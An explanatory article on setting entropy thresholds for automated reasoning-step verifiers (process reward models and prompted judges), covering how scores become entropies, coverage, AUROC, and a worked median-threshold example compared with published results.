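# Entropy thresholds for trusting an automated verifier's step judgements without human review

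## Automated checking of reasoning steps and the cost of human review

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out a chain of reasoning, and one bad step can make all the later steps wrong. An automated verifier is a model that reads such a chain and labels each step correct or incorrect. Verifiers also make mistakes, so their users have to decide which labels to accept and which to have a person check. One simple rule is to set an entropy threshold, accepting labels below it and sending those above it to human review. Entropy measures how evenly the verifier's probability is split between the two labels. If low-entropy labels do tend to be correct, experts can spend their time on the uncertain ones. Most research on this question concerns mathematics.

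### What a verifier reads and returns

A step is the unit of a solution that the verifier judges at once. Steps have no natural size, and researchers mostly use formatting to define them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study on which much later work builds, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained their model to start each step on a new line. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines.

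Labelling steps as correct or wrong also requires a convention for steps that reason properly from an earlier mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems, count such a step as wrong. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tell their verifier to judge only the move from the previous step to the next, so it would accept the same step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, record only the position of the first error, because correctness can become ambiguous after it. A verifier's error count therefore depends partly on which convention the human labels follow.

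The verifier gives each step a score p, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. The label is normally "correct" if p is above 0.5 and "incorrect" if it is below.

Some verifiers are process reward models (PRMs), which developers train to score steps. In the basic design described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the model takes in the problem and the solution so far, and a final function converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts a single token (a word or part of a word) after each step, and the probability of that token gives the score. Other PRMs write their verdicts as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one version that gives only a verdict on each step and another that writes a rationale first.

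A prompted judge, by contrast, is a general language model instructed to act as a verifier, without special training for the job. Ye and colleagues ask theirs whether the next step contains an error, then rescale the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" to add up to 1. If "no" has probability 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This method requires access to the token probabilities. One cannot compute entropy from a single "yes" or "no" without probabilities, which is what Pandit and colleagues collected from their judges, but one can estimate it by sampling several critiques of the same step.

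Neither kind is better in every comparison. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 as a prompted judge reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps, while the best of six open PRMs reached 64.2%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on correct items and the accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%.) But those PRMs were built on much weaker models than GPT-5. Gadetsky and colleagues held the underlying model fixed and found that their trained PRM located first errors better than the prompted judge on all four problem sets. A judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of its prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one stricter prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy in judging whole proofs by 27.3%.

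### Two meanings of a PRM score

Some process reward model (PRM) scores estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate whether a solution that continues from that step will reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls the first "correctness" and the second "value".

Value scores come from an effort to avoid human labelling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they had a model finish the solution eight times from that step and compared each final answer with the known one. Their soft estimate is the share of attempts that succeed, and their hard estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.375 on the soft estimate and 1 on the hard one.

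A step's value often doesn't reflect whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step can earn a high value because the model corrects itself later, and a right step can earn a low value because the model makes a mistake later. To measure the effect on verifiers, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. Their measure, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

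| Source of the training labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A prompted judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Repeated completions, as in *Math-Shepherd* | 860,000 | 40.1 |

Human labels gave better results with less than a third of the data. An entropy rule also makes mistakes when it treats the solver's chance of finishing correctly as the probability that a step is correct. If the solver finishes a problem correctly half the time after a correct line of algebra, that line has a value of about 0.5 and entropy near its maximum, so the rule sends a correct step to a person. A wrong step that the solver nearly always repairs has a value near 1 and entropy near 0, so the rule accepts a false "correct" label without review. From here on, a score means the probability that the step itself is correct.

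### What human checking costs

The human labels in that comparison come from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but misleading step. The researchers originally collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, then removed quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not finish. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. The researchers also included unannounced test questions during the work.

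To save money, the project had labellers stop at the first wrong step. They mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since those were the most instructive. Human feedback was still too expensive for some of the comparisons the researchers wanted, and they used their large PRM instead of people to label data for smaller models.

A set of 800,000 labels is small compared with what a model can produce. To test their PRM, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, or 930,000 in total. That is about nine times as many solutions as their labellers had covered in the whole project.

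Harder mathematics costs far more per step. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, much of it by people with advanced degrees in mathematics, for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. That is about 16 minutes a step, including three rounds of review. At the same rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take some 215,000 hours, or more than a hundred working years. (PRM800K itself must have gone much faster, since its problems are easier.)

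The supply of machine-written mathematics has grown. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not made public. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) is part of a series of posts about how papers now take little effort to produce but still take a lot to referee. In it, the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Automated checking of this kind is already ordinary practice, but how much of it people need to check again remains an open question.

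### The entropy rule and its four outcomes

For a verifier with two possible verdicts and a score of p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

with H set to 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 gives 1 bit, the most possible. A score of 0.9 gives 0.47 bits, and 0.99 gives 0.08. The formula treats p and 1 − p alike, so a score of 0.1 also gives 0.47 bits: a firm "incorrect" has the same low entropy as a firm "correct".

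If a step's entropy is below a chosen threshold, the rule accepts the verifier's label; otherwise, a person reviews the step. With a threshold of 0.47 bits, for instance, the rule accepts labels whose scores are above about 0.9 or below about 0.1. The rule does not check whether those labels are correct, and the verifier may not be calibrated, so a score of 0.99 does not guarantee that it is right 99% of the time.

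Each label is in fact right or wrong, and the rule either trusts it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Entropy below the threshold: label trusted | Entropy at or above the threshold: person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | Good label accepted at no human cost | **False negative**: needless review |
| **Label is wrong** | **False positive**: the error stands | Reviewer has the chance to correct it |

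The rule lowers accuracy when it trusts a wrong label (a false positive) and adds unnecessary review work when it sends a correct label to a person (a false negative). A wrong label sent to a person (the bottom right cell) may still go uncorrected because reviewers also make mistakes, as the 75% pass mark for PRM800K labellers suggests.

These terms describe the rule's mistakes. The verifier can make two kinds of mistake: a wrong pass, where it labels a faulty step correct, and a wrong flag, where it labels a correct step faulty. Either can become a false positive. A faulty step with a score of 0.97 is a wrong pass with an entropy of 0.19 bits, and a correct step with a score of 0.03 is a wrong flag with the same entropy. With a threshold of 0.47 bits, the rule accepts both labels without human review. If the faulty step had scored 0.6, its entropy would have been 0.97 bits and a person would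 have reviewed it.

Verifiers differ in the kind of error they tend to make. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct, so they err mostly by accepting incorrect steps. In tests by Naik and colleagues, a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made models more likely to reject correct proofs.

The literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently. Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for a wrong pass, in which the judge accepts a flawed proof. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses "false positive" for a wrong step with a high training score, while Lightman and colleagues use it for a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

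### Coverage and AUROC

Suppose a verifier has labelled five steps. Three labels are right, with entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 bits, and two are wrong, with entropies of 0.5 and 0.9 bits.

Coverage is the share of labels that the rule accepts without human review. With a threshold of 0.55 bits, the rule accepts the labels at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so coverage is three in five, or 60%. One of those three is wrong (a false positive), and the correct label at 0.6 goes to a person needlessly (a false negative). Lowering the threshold to 0.4 removes the false positive, but coverage falls to 40% and a person must read three steps instead of two. Ye and colleagues also report results by coverage, keeping only their most confident labels. At 60% coverage, they retain 691 of 1,152 steps.

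The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well entropy separates right labels from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, three right labels and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right label has the lower entropy in every pair except one, where its entropy is 0.6 and the wrong label's is 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that some threshold separates all the right labels from all the wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen, so it is 0.83 for both thresholds in the example, even though using one means trusting a wrong label and using the other does not.

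## How a verifier's scores are turned into an entropy

The entropy formula takes one score per step. A verifier that answers in words can produce that score by giving its verdict immediately or writing a critique first, and it can judge the step once or many times. These choices can change the step's entropy enough to affect whether a person reviews it.

In an invented example, a verifier must decide whether the step "x² = 9, so x = 3" in a solution to a geometry problem contains an error. It writes ten short critiques, each ending in "yes" or "no". Seven point out that x is a length and cannot be negative, and the score after each is 0.95. The other three object that x could also be −3, but the verdict after each is close, with a score of 0.4.

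### One pass over the verdict token

The method that needs the least computation reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" once, rescales them to add up to 1 and puts the result into the entropy formula. Suppose the verifier writes only the first of the ten critiques. "No" then has a probability of 0.76 and "yes" 0.04, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The score is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that this needs no pass beyond the one that produces the verdict.

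Rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1 can hide the fact that the verifier was unlikely to give either answer. If "no" had a probability of 0.019 and "yes" 0.001, the score would still be 0.95, although the verifier would have written something else with a probability of 0.98. Checking that the two probabilities add up to a reasonable total before using the score would catch this. The unit of entropy also needs checking, because many papers write "log" without giving the base. With natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 instead of 1, and a threshold of 0.47 bits becomes 0.33 nats.

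Several tokens can spell the same verdict ("No", "no", "NO"), so the user has to decide which ones to count. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested how much this matters. They had three open models judge their own answers to mathematics problems, and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that matched each verdict. A crude rule that accepts any token beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of one model, Gemma 3, including "not" and "November", but switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011. Using only the 20 most likely tokens, which is all that commercial services often return, had even less effect. For the AUROC, they ranked answers by the score itself, not by entropy.

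Discarding the probabilities and keeping only the verdict lowered the AUROC far more. When Qwen2.5 judged its answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

The one-pass method works worst when the verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared judges that wrote an explanation before rating a text with judges that rated it immediately. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without. They suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning, so the probabilities no longer reflect its initial uncertainty.

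Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a more extreme case in fact-checking, where a model wrote out its reasoning and then chose among four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998, so the entropy was always less than 0.001 bits. This leaves almost no variation for a threshold to separate. Xu argues that the model has already decided in its written reasoning, and that the verdict token only copies that decision.

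Xu ran this test on gpt-oss-120b through a second hosting service because the first did not return token probabilities. With the same prompt and cases, the verdicts from the two services matched only 78% of the time, so a threshold set on one service may not suit another, even when the model has the same name.

The result of a single pass on the invented step also depends on chance. If the verifier had happened to write one of the three objections first, the score would have been 0.4, the entropy 0.97 bits and the label "incorrect".

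### Votes over repeated samples

Asking the verifier several times and counting the verdicts can reduce the role of luck. In the example, seven critiques out of ten find no error, so the vote entropy is H(0.7) = 0.88 bits, three times the one-pass figure. With a threshold of 0.47 bits, the label would have been accepted after the first critique alone, but it goes to human review after the vote.

Vote entropy needs no token probabilities, so it works with services that return only text, but it requires ten critiques instead of one. The voters can also be different models, as in the panels of judges that *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studies.

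Votes are a coarse measure. Ten of them can split in only six ways if one ignores which side wins, and these are the possible entropies:

| Split of ten votes | Vote entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 |

Many steps will therefore have the same entropy, and no threshold can separate them. A user who wants to trust exactly half the labels may have to choose at random among those with the same split. Counting votes also leaves out how firm each verdict was, so three firm objections give the same 0.88 bits as three hesitant ones.

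Small samples also make a verifier look more certain than it is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that entropy calculated directly from sample counts is too low on average, a bias known to statisticians since the 1950s. Suppose a verifier objects to a step 10% of the time in the long run, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Ten samples will contain no objections about 35% of the time, and the vote entropy is then 0. The average vote entropy over many sets of ten samples is 0.38 bits. More samples shrink the gap, but the computation grows in proportion.

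Ba and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel has zero vote entropy whether it is right or wrong. This is a further weakness of unanimity, and more samples do not fix it. If all ten critiques miss the same mistake, the rule accepts a wrong label with the lowest possible entropy. The other methods here have the same weakness because they all measure doubt, and there may be no doubt to measure when a mistake is shared.

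### CoT Entropy

Ye and colleagues designed a method that keeps both the repeated samples and the probabilities. They named it CoT Entropy, after "chain of thought", which here means the critique that the verifier writes before its verdict. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten critiques at temperature 1.0, each ending in "yes" or "no". (Temperature sets how random the sampling is. Near 0, the model writes almost the same text every time.)
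2. After each critique, read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them, which gives ten scores p1 to p10.
3. Average the scores: p̄ = (p1 + … + p10) / 10.
4. Take the entropy of the average, H(p̄).

For the invented step, the average is (7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.785, and the entropy is 0.75 bits. This is lower than the vote entropy because each of the three objections scored 0.4, which lowers the average less than a full vote against the step, counted as 0. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the label would be accepted without human review under CoT Entropy but not under vote entropy.

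In theory, the average should give more weight to critiques that the model is more likely to write. Sampling does this automatically, because the model produces those critiques more often.

The idea comes from semantic entropy, a method for open-ended questions that groups a model's answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Grouping a verifier's critiques is easy because each ends in one of two verdicts. The paper's description of the procedure differs slightly from its formula. The formula averages the probabilities of both verdicts across all critiques, while the description adds up, within each group, only the probability of the verdict each critique reached. For the invented step, the description's method gives 0.787 after rescaling instead of 0.785, and the entropy is still 0.75 bits. The two methods can differ more on other steps, so anyone who reuses a published threshold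 should know which one produced it.

Ye and colleagues take the label from a separate critique, generated at a temperature of 0.1, rather than from the ten used for the entropy. That makes eleven generations per step, or 12,672 for the 1,152 steps in their test. The label can therefore contradict the ten critiques. If all ten firmly find no error but the separate one finds an error, the entropy is close to 0, so the rule accepts the label "incorrect" even though ten of the eleven critiques contradict it. Taking the label from the average score avoids this. In the example, the average is 0.785, so the label is "correct".

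In the same study, asking the verifier for critiques also changed its labels, raising its F1 for finding faulty steps from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowering its overall accuracy from 84% to 77%. Without critiques, it labelled nearly every step as correct, which gives high accuracy when only 11% of steps are faulty.

CoT Entropy loses its advantage over voting if the verdict token only copies a decision already made in the critique, as Xu found. Each score is then close to 0 or 1, so the average is just the share of votes. In the example, seven scores of 1 and three of 0 average 0.7, and the entropy goes back up to 0.88 bits. Ye and colleagues' prompt also asks for the reasoning before the verdict, as in Xu's test, but they found that a version based on votes alone performed worse. This suggests that their verifier's probabilities still carried some information. It is easy to check whether another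 verifier's do by looking at the spread of scores after each critique.

*Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that has the model argue for each possible verdict in turn, then reads the probabilities of all the verdicts after each argument. Its advantage is that the model has to consider an objection that ten random critiques might never raise. The judgement is stable if "correct" stays likely even after the model has argued that the step is wrong, and unstable if the probabilities follow whichever argument came last. The method averages each verdict's probability over the arguments and reports low uncertainty only if exactly one average passes a threshold. It needs n + n² calls for n verdicts, which is six for "yes" and "no" but thirty for a rating from 1 to 5. It outputs a label of high or low uncertainty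 rather than an entropy.

### Naive entropy over the words of the critique

Another approach measures the uncertainty of everything the verifier writes, not only the verdict. It has two common versions. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) gives a formula that takes the entropy over possible next tokens at each position, usually counting only the 20 most likely, and then averages over the text. The naive entropy that Ye and colleagues use for comparison averages the log probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, over the length of each critique and over the ten critiques.

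Both versions mix uncertainty about the verdict with variation in wording. A verifier can approve a step with "this follows", "the algebra checks out" or "no problem here". If it assigns these phrases equal probability, its entropy is high at that point even if it is certain that the step is correct. The verdict is also such a small part of the text that it barely affects the average. Suppose a critique has 49 tokens of explanation with an average entropy of 0.8 bits, followed by one verdict token. The average over all 50 tokens is 0.790 bits if the verdict has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and 0.804 bits if it has an entropy of 1 bit, meaning that both verdicts are equally likely. A small change in phrasing would change the average by more than that.

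In tests by Ye and colleagues, naive entropy was worse than guessing at separating right labels from wrong ones. It is also on a different scale, reaching up to 4.3 bits over 20 possible tokens, so a threshold chosen for the entropy over verdicts can't be used for naive entropy.

The table compares the four methods, using the critiques described above.

| Method | Critiques per step | Token probabilities needed? | Entropy of the invented step |
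|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | One, or none | Yes | 0.29 bits (0.97 with an unlucky critique) |
| Votes | Ten | No | 0.88 bits |
| CoT Entropy | Ten, plus one for the label | Yes | 0.75 bits |
| Naive entropy | Ten | Yes | Depends on the wording |

### Disagreement between critiques and doubt within them

An average score near 0.5 can arise in two ways. Ba and colleagues make this point about panels, where they average the probabilities given by several models and take the entropy of the result. The judges may each be undecided, or they may be confident and disagree. The same is true of ten critiques by one verifier, and a standard formula separates the two:

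H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pi)] + average of H(pi)

The last term is the aleatoric part, which is the verdict's entropy given each critique, averaged over the critiques. The part in square brackets is the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between critiques. It is the mutual information between the critique and the verdict, or how much knowing the critique reduces uncertainty about the verdict on average. It is never negative and is 0 when every critique leads to the same score.

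For the invented step, a score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.286 bits and a score of 0.4 has 0.971 bits. The aleatoric part is therefore (7 × 0.286 + 3 × 0.971) / 10 = 0.49 bits. Subtracting this from the total of 0.75 bits leaves an epistemic part of 0.26 bits. About two thirds of the entropy comes from uncertainty within individual critiques, much of it from the three objections with scores of 0.4.

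Other sets of critiques with a similar total can divide quite differently:

| Scores after the ten critiques | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.785 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Seven at 0.95, three at 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Eight at 1, two at 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

A threshold on the total treats these three steps almost alike. Ye and colleagues consider this appropriate for verification, which aims to catch likely mistakes whatever their cause.

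They also interpret epistemic uncertainty as the verifier's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the labels, such as disagreement between human labellers. In their tests the epistemic part worked almost as well as the total, and they conclude that most of the mistakes they identified came from lack of knowledge. But the result could also occur if the verdict token mostly copies the critique, because the aleatoric part is then close to 0 for every step and the epistemic part is nearly the whole total, whatever the source of the mistakes.

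The names also imply more than the calculation measures. The epistemic part depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the verifier would write the same critique ten times, so the disagreement would vanish even though the verifier had learned nothing. The verifier's uncertainty after a critique also does not directly measure how much human labellers would disagree. It is safer to read the two parts as disagreement between critiques and uncertainty after each critique.

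### The entropy of the model that wrote the solution

All the entropies described so far are the verifier's. The model that wrote the solution also has an entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities for the next token were. The two are easy to confuse because research on PRMs uses both and applies thresholds to both.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use the solution writer's entropy to decide where steps begin and end. Their method, EDU-PRM (short for Entropy-Driven Uncertainty Process Reward Model), replaces the usual division at line breaks. As the model writes a solution, the method computes the entropy over possible next tokens at each position:

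H_t = −Σ P_v log(P_v + ε)

P_v is the probability of token v, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. When H_t exceeds 1.0, the method ends the current step and splits the solution into two branches, one continuing with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Each branch then keeps taking the most likely token until entropy is high again. The method ignores high entropy at symbols such as opening brackets, where it has more to do with notation than with reasoning.

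The result is a tree of solutions. Each fragment's training label depends on whether the solutions containing it reach the right final answer, so no person or judge has to label the steps. From 7,500 problems, Cao and colleagues produced about 1.42 million training examples. Their larger PRM judged solutions to MATH problems in ProcessBench with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a strong existing PRM of the same size. Because the labels depend on final answers, such a PRM's scores are estimates of value, and their entropy has the drawbacks already described for value scores.

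The words at the branching points were mostly "then", "if", "thus" and "so". At these points a solution can go in several directions, and more than one may be right. A model choosing between factoring an equation and completing the square may be evenly split, which gives high entropy, even though a verifier would confidently approve either choice. A model can also copy a wrong number with great confidence, so its own entropy is low where the mistake is.

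The writer's entropy can also be used to choose training data. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) compute an uncertainty for each candidate solution from its token probabilities, and use it to guide which data they generate for a PRM. Their formula sums a term for every token without dividing by the length, so longer solutions tend to get higher uncertainty.

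The thresholds are not interchangeable either. In EDU-PRM, the threshold controls how often a solution branches. Lowering it from 2.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 58.1% and increased average output length from 1,880 to 3,047 tokens. The entropy of a verifier with two verdicts never exceeds 1 bit, so the EDU-PRM setting of 1.0 would send only exact ties to a person, or nothing if the entropy were computed with natural logarithms.

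## What a median entropy threshold accepts and what it gets wrong

A median threshold accepts the half of the labels with the lowest entropy and sends the rest to a person. It needs no labelled examples, and the user knows in advance how many labels will need review. But the error rate among the accepted labels depends on the verifier and the material. With figures close to those of one tested verifier, about 13% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

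### Any entropy threshold is a symmetric band

Scores of p and 1 − p have the same entropy, so any entropy threshold corresponds to two scores, t (below 0.5) and 1 − t. The rule accepts a label if its score is below t or above 1 − t, and a person reviews labels with scores in between.

| Entropy threshold in bits | Trusts "incorrect" if the score is below | Trusts "correct" if the score is above |
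|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With two possible verdicts, entropy therefore ranks labels by confidence in the same order as the probability of the chosen verdict. Lu and Smith (2025) make this point about two-way classification in general in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. A user could set a minimum probability for the chosen verdict instead of calculating entropy. The two measures can rank labels differently only when there are three or more verdicts. For example, if a verifier could also answer "neutral", probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would have 1.37 bits, even though the leading verdict has the same probability in both cases.

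The band is equally wide on both sides even if the verifier's "incorrect" labels are much less reliable than its "correct" ones. Users who think one kind of mistake is worse than the other need two thresholds.

### What the median fixes and what it leaves open

The median is attractive mainly because it requires only the verifier's own entropies. By contrast, a user who wants to hold the error rate below a chosen limit, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does, first needs human labels for a sample. The median also makes the amount of human review predictable. For 1,000 steps, people review 500, which would take about 133 hours at *Hard2Verify*'s rate of 16 minutes a step.

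The scale of the entropies makes no difference either. A user who computes them with natural logarithms instead of base 2 gets a different median but trusts the same labels. The user also trusts the same labels after correcting an overconfident verifier with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. Dividing the log-odds by 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, but the order of the labels stays the same. Partly for this reason, Lu and Smith rank labels instead of fixing a threshold.

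*Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a similar argument for a percentile cut-off on the entropy of a solution writer's tokens. Entropies differ so much between models and datasets that a fixed cut-off such as 3 might select no tokens in some solutions.

A median threshold determines only the coverage, which is 50%. Its calculation doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, so it would accept half of them even if the entropies were random. In Xu's fact-checking test, every entropy was below 0.001 bits, so a median would have split the verdicts by differences too small to mean much. A fixed threshold of 0.47 bits would have accepted them all, which might at least have alerted the user to the problem.

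### A worked example with 1,000 labels

Suppose a verifier labels 1,000 steps, 780 of them correctly, and its entropy has an AUROC of 0.68, the figure Ye and colleagues report for CoT Entropy. These numbers do not determine how many wrong labels fall below the median entropy, because that also depends on how the entropies of right and wrong labels are distributed.

A common simplification is to treat the two groups as normal distributions with equal variance. Entropies here lie between 0 and 1 bit, so they can't be exactly normal. But only their order matters, so the model works if some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups normal with equal variance.

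In the calculation, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse:

1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.68) = 0.661.
2. With the right labels centred on 0, the median c solves 0.78 Φ(c) + 0.22 Φ(c − 0.661) = 0.5, which gives c = 0.141.
3. The rule trusts 780 × Φ(0.141) = 434 right labels and 220 × Φ(−0.520) = 66 wrong ones.

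Of the 500 trusted labels, 66 (13%) are false positives, meaning the label is wrong. The other half contains 154 wrong labels and 346 false negatives, which are correct labels that the threshold rejected. A random half would have contained 110 wrong labels, so entropy helps. If reviewers correct every mistake in the rejected half, accuracy over all 1,000 steps rises from 78% to 93%, compared with 89% if they review a random half.

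Most of the false negatives come from setting the threshold at the median, not from weak entropy scores. The trusted half holds only 500 of the 780 right labels, so at least 280 must go to review even if entropy separates right from wrong labels perfectly. The other 66 go to review because 66 wrong labels are in the trusted half.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Share of labels trusted | Wrong labels trusted (false positives) | Error rate among trusted labels | Right labels reviewed (false negatives) | Wrong labels reviewed |
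|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 7% | 687 | 213 |
| 20% | 18 | 9% | 598 | 202 |
| 30% | 32 | 11% | 512 | 188 |
| **50% (median)** | **66** | **13%** | **346** | **154** |
| 70% | 112 | 16% | 192 | 108 |
| 80% | 141 | 18% | 121 | 79 |
| 90% | 174 | 19% | 54 | 46 |
| 100% | 220 | 22% | 0 | 0 |

A stricter threshold buys little accuracy for the extra work. Trusting only the lowest fifth means reviewing 800 steps instead of 500, and about 9% of the trusted labels are still wrong. To bring the rate down to 5%, the rule could trust only about 26 of the 1,000 labels. (That last figure depends on the far tail of the curves, where the model is least dependable.)

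A better entropy measure would help more. With an AUROC of 0.8, the median threshold would accept 37 wrong labels instead of 66, and with 0.9 it would accept 15.

The verifier's accuracy matters at least as much. If 950 of the 1,000 labels are right and the AUROC is still 0.68, the median threshold accepts only 13 wrong labels, under 3% of the labels it accepts. But it is hardly better at catching mistakes, since it accepts 13 of the 50 wrong labels (26%), compared with 66 of 220 (30%) before. The accepted half has fewer mistakes mainly because the verifier made fewer. Of the 500 labels that people review, 463 are now right.

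### How the model compares with measured results

No published study seems to have tested a median threshold, which accepts about half the labels, on a verifier's step labels. Ye and colleagues come close, but the lowest coverage they report separately is 60%. One of their summary scores covers every level from 30% up, which includes the median but doesn't isolate it. They also measure F1, not the error rate among trusted labels.

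Ba and colleagues did test a median cut, but on panels of language models that judged whole answers rather than steps. They report the error rate in the half of the verdicts with the lowest entropy. The next table compares their results for the entropy of the panel's average probability with the two-curve model's predictions from each benchmark's error rate and AUROC.

| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts overall | AUROC | Wrong in the lower half, measured | Wrong in the lower half, predicted |
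|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred chatbot answers) | 34.3% | 0.674 | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 0.728 | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0% | 0.787 | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 0.623 | 29.0% | 28.9% |
| LLMEval² (answer quality) | 21.0% | 0.553 | 19.0% | 18.5% |

The predictions are all within 1.3 percentage points, which is some reason to trust the worked example. The last two rows are weaker evidence because their trials had only 83 and 40 test items respectively. The benefit of the same rule also varies widely. MMLU and LLMEval² have similar error rates overall, but the median threshold cut the error rate by about two thirds on one and a tenth on the other.

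### When many labels have the same entropy

The two curves assume that no two labels have exactly the same entropy, which is often false when entropy is calculated from votes. Suppose a verifier writes ten critiques for each of 1,000 steps, and all ten agree on 600 of the steps. Those 600 steps have a vote entropy of 0, so the median is also 0. The usual rule accepts only labels with entropy below the threshold, and since entropy can't be below 0, it accepts none. If the rule also includes labels at the threshold, it accepts all 600.

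Neither version accepts half the labels. The user could reach half by picking 500 of the 600 unanimous labels at random, but that would not reduce the error rate. If 48 of the 600 are wrong (8%), a random 500 will contain about 40 wrong ones, which is also 8%.

In *A²Search* (2025), several models vote on whether evidence supports an answer to a question. The users of such a system have only a few settings to choose from:

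| Votes required | Share of candidates accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 96% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 99% |

A user who wanted 90% agreement would have to raise the cut-off from two "supported" votes to three, which gives 96% agreement but loses nearly half of the accepted candidates. These cut-offs are on vote counts, not entropy, but vote entropy has the same gaps between achievable levels of agreement.

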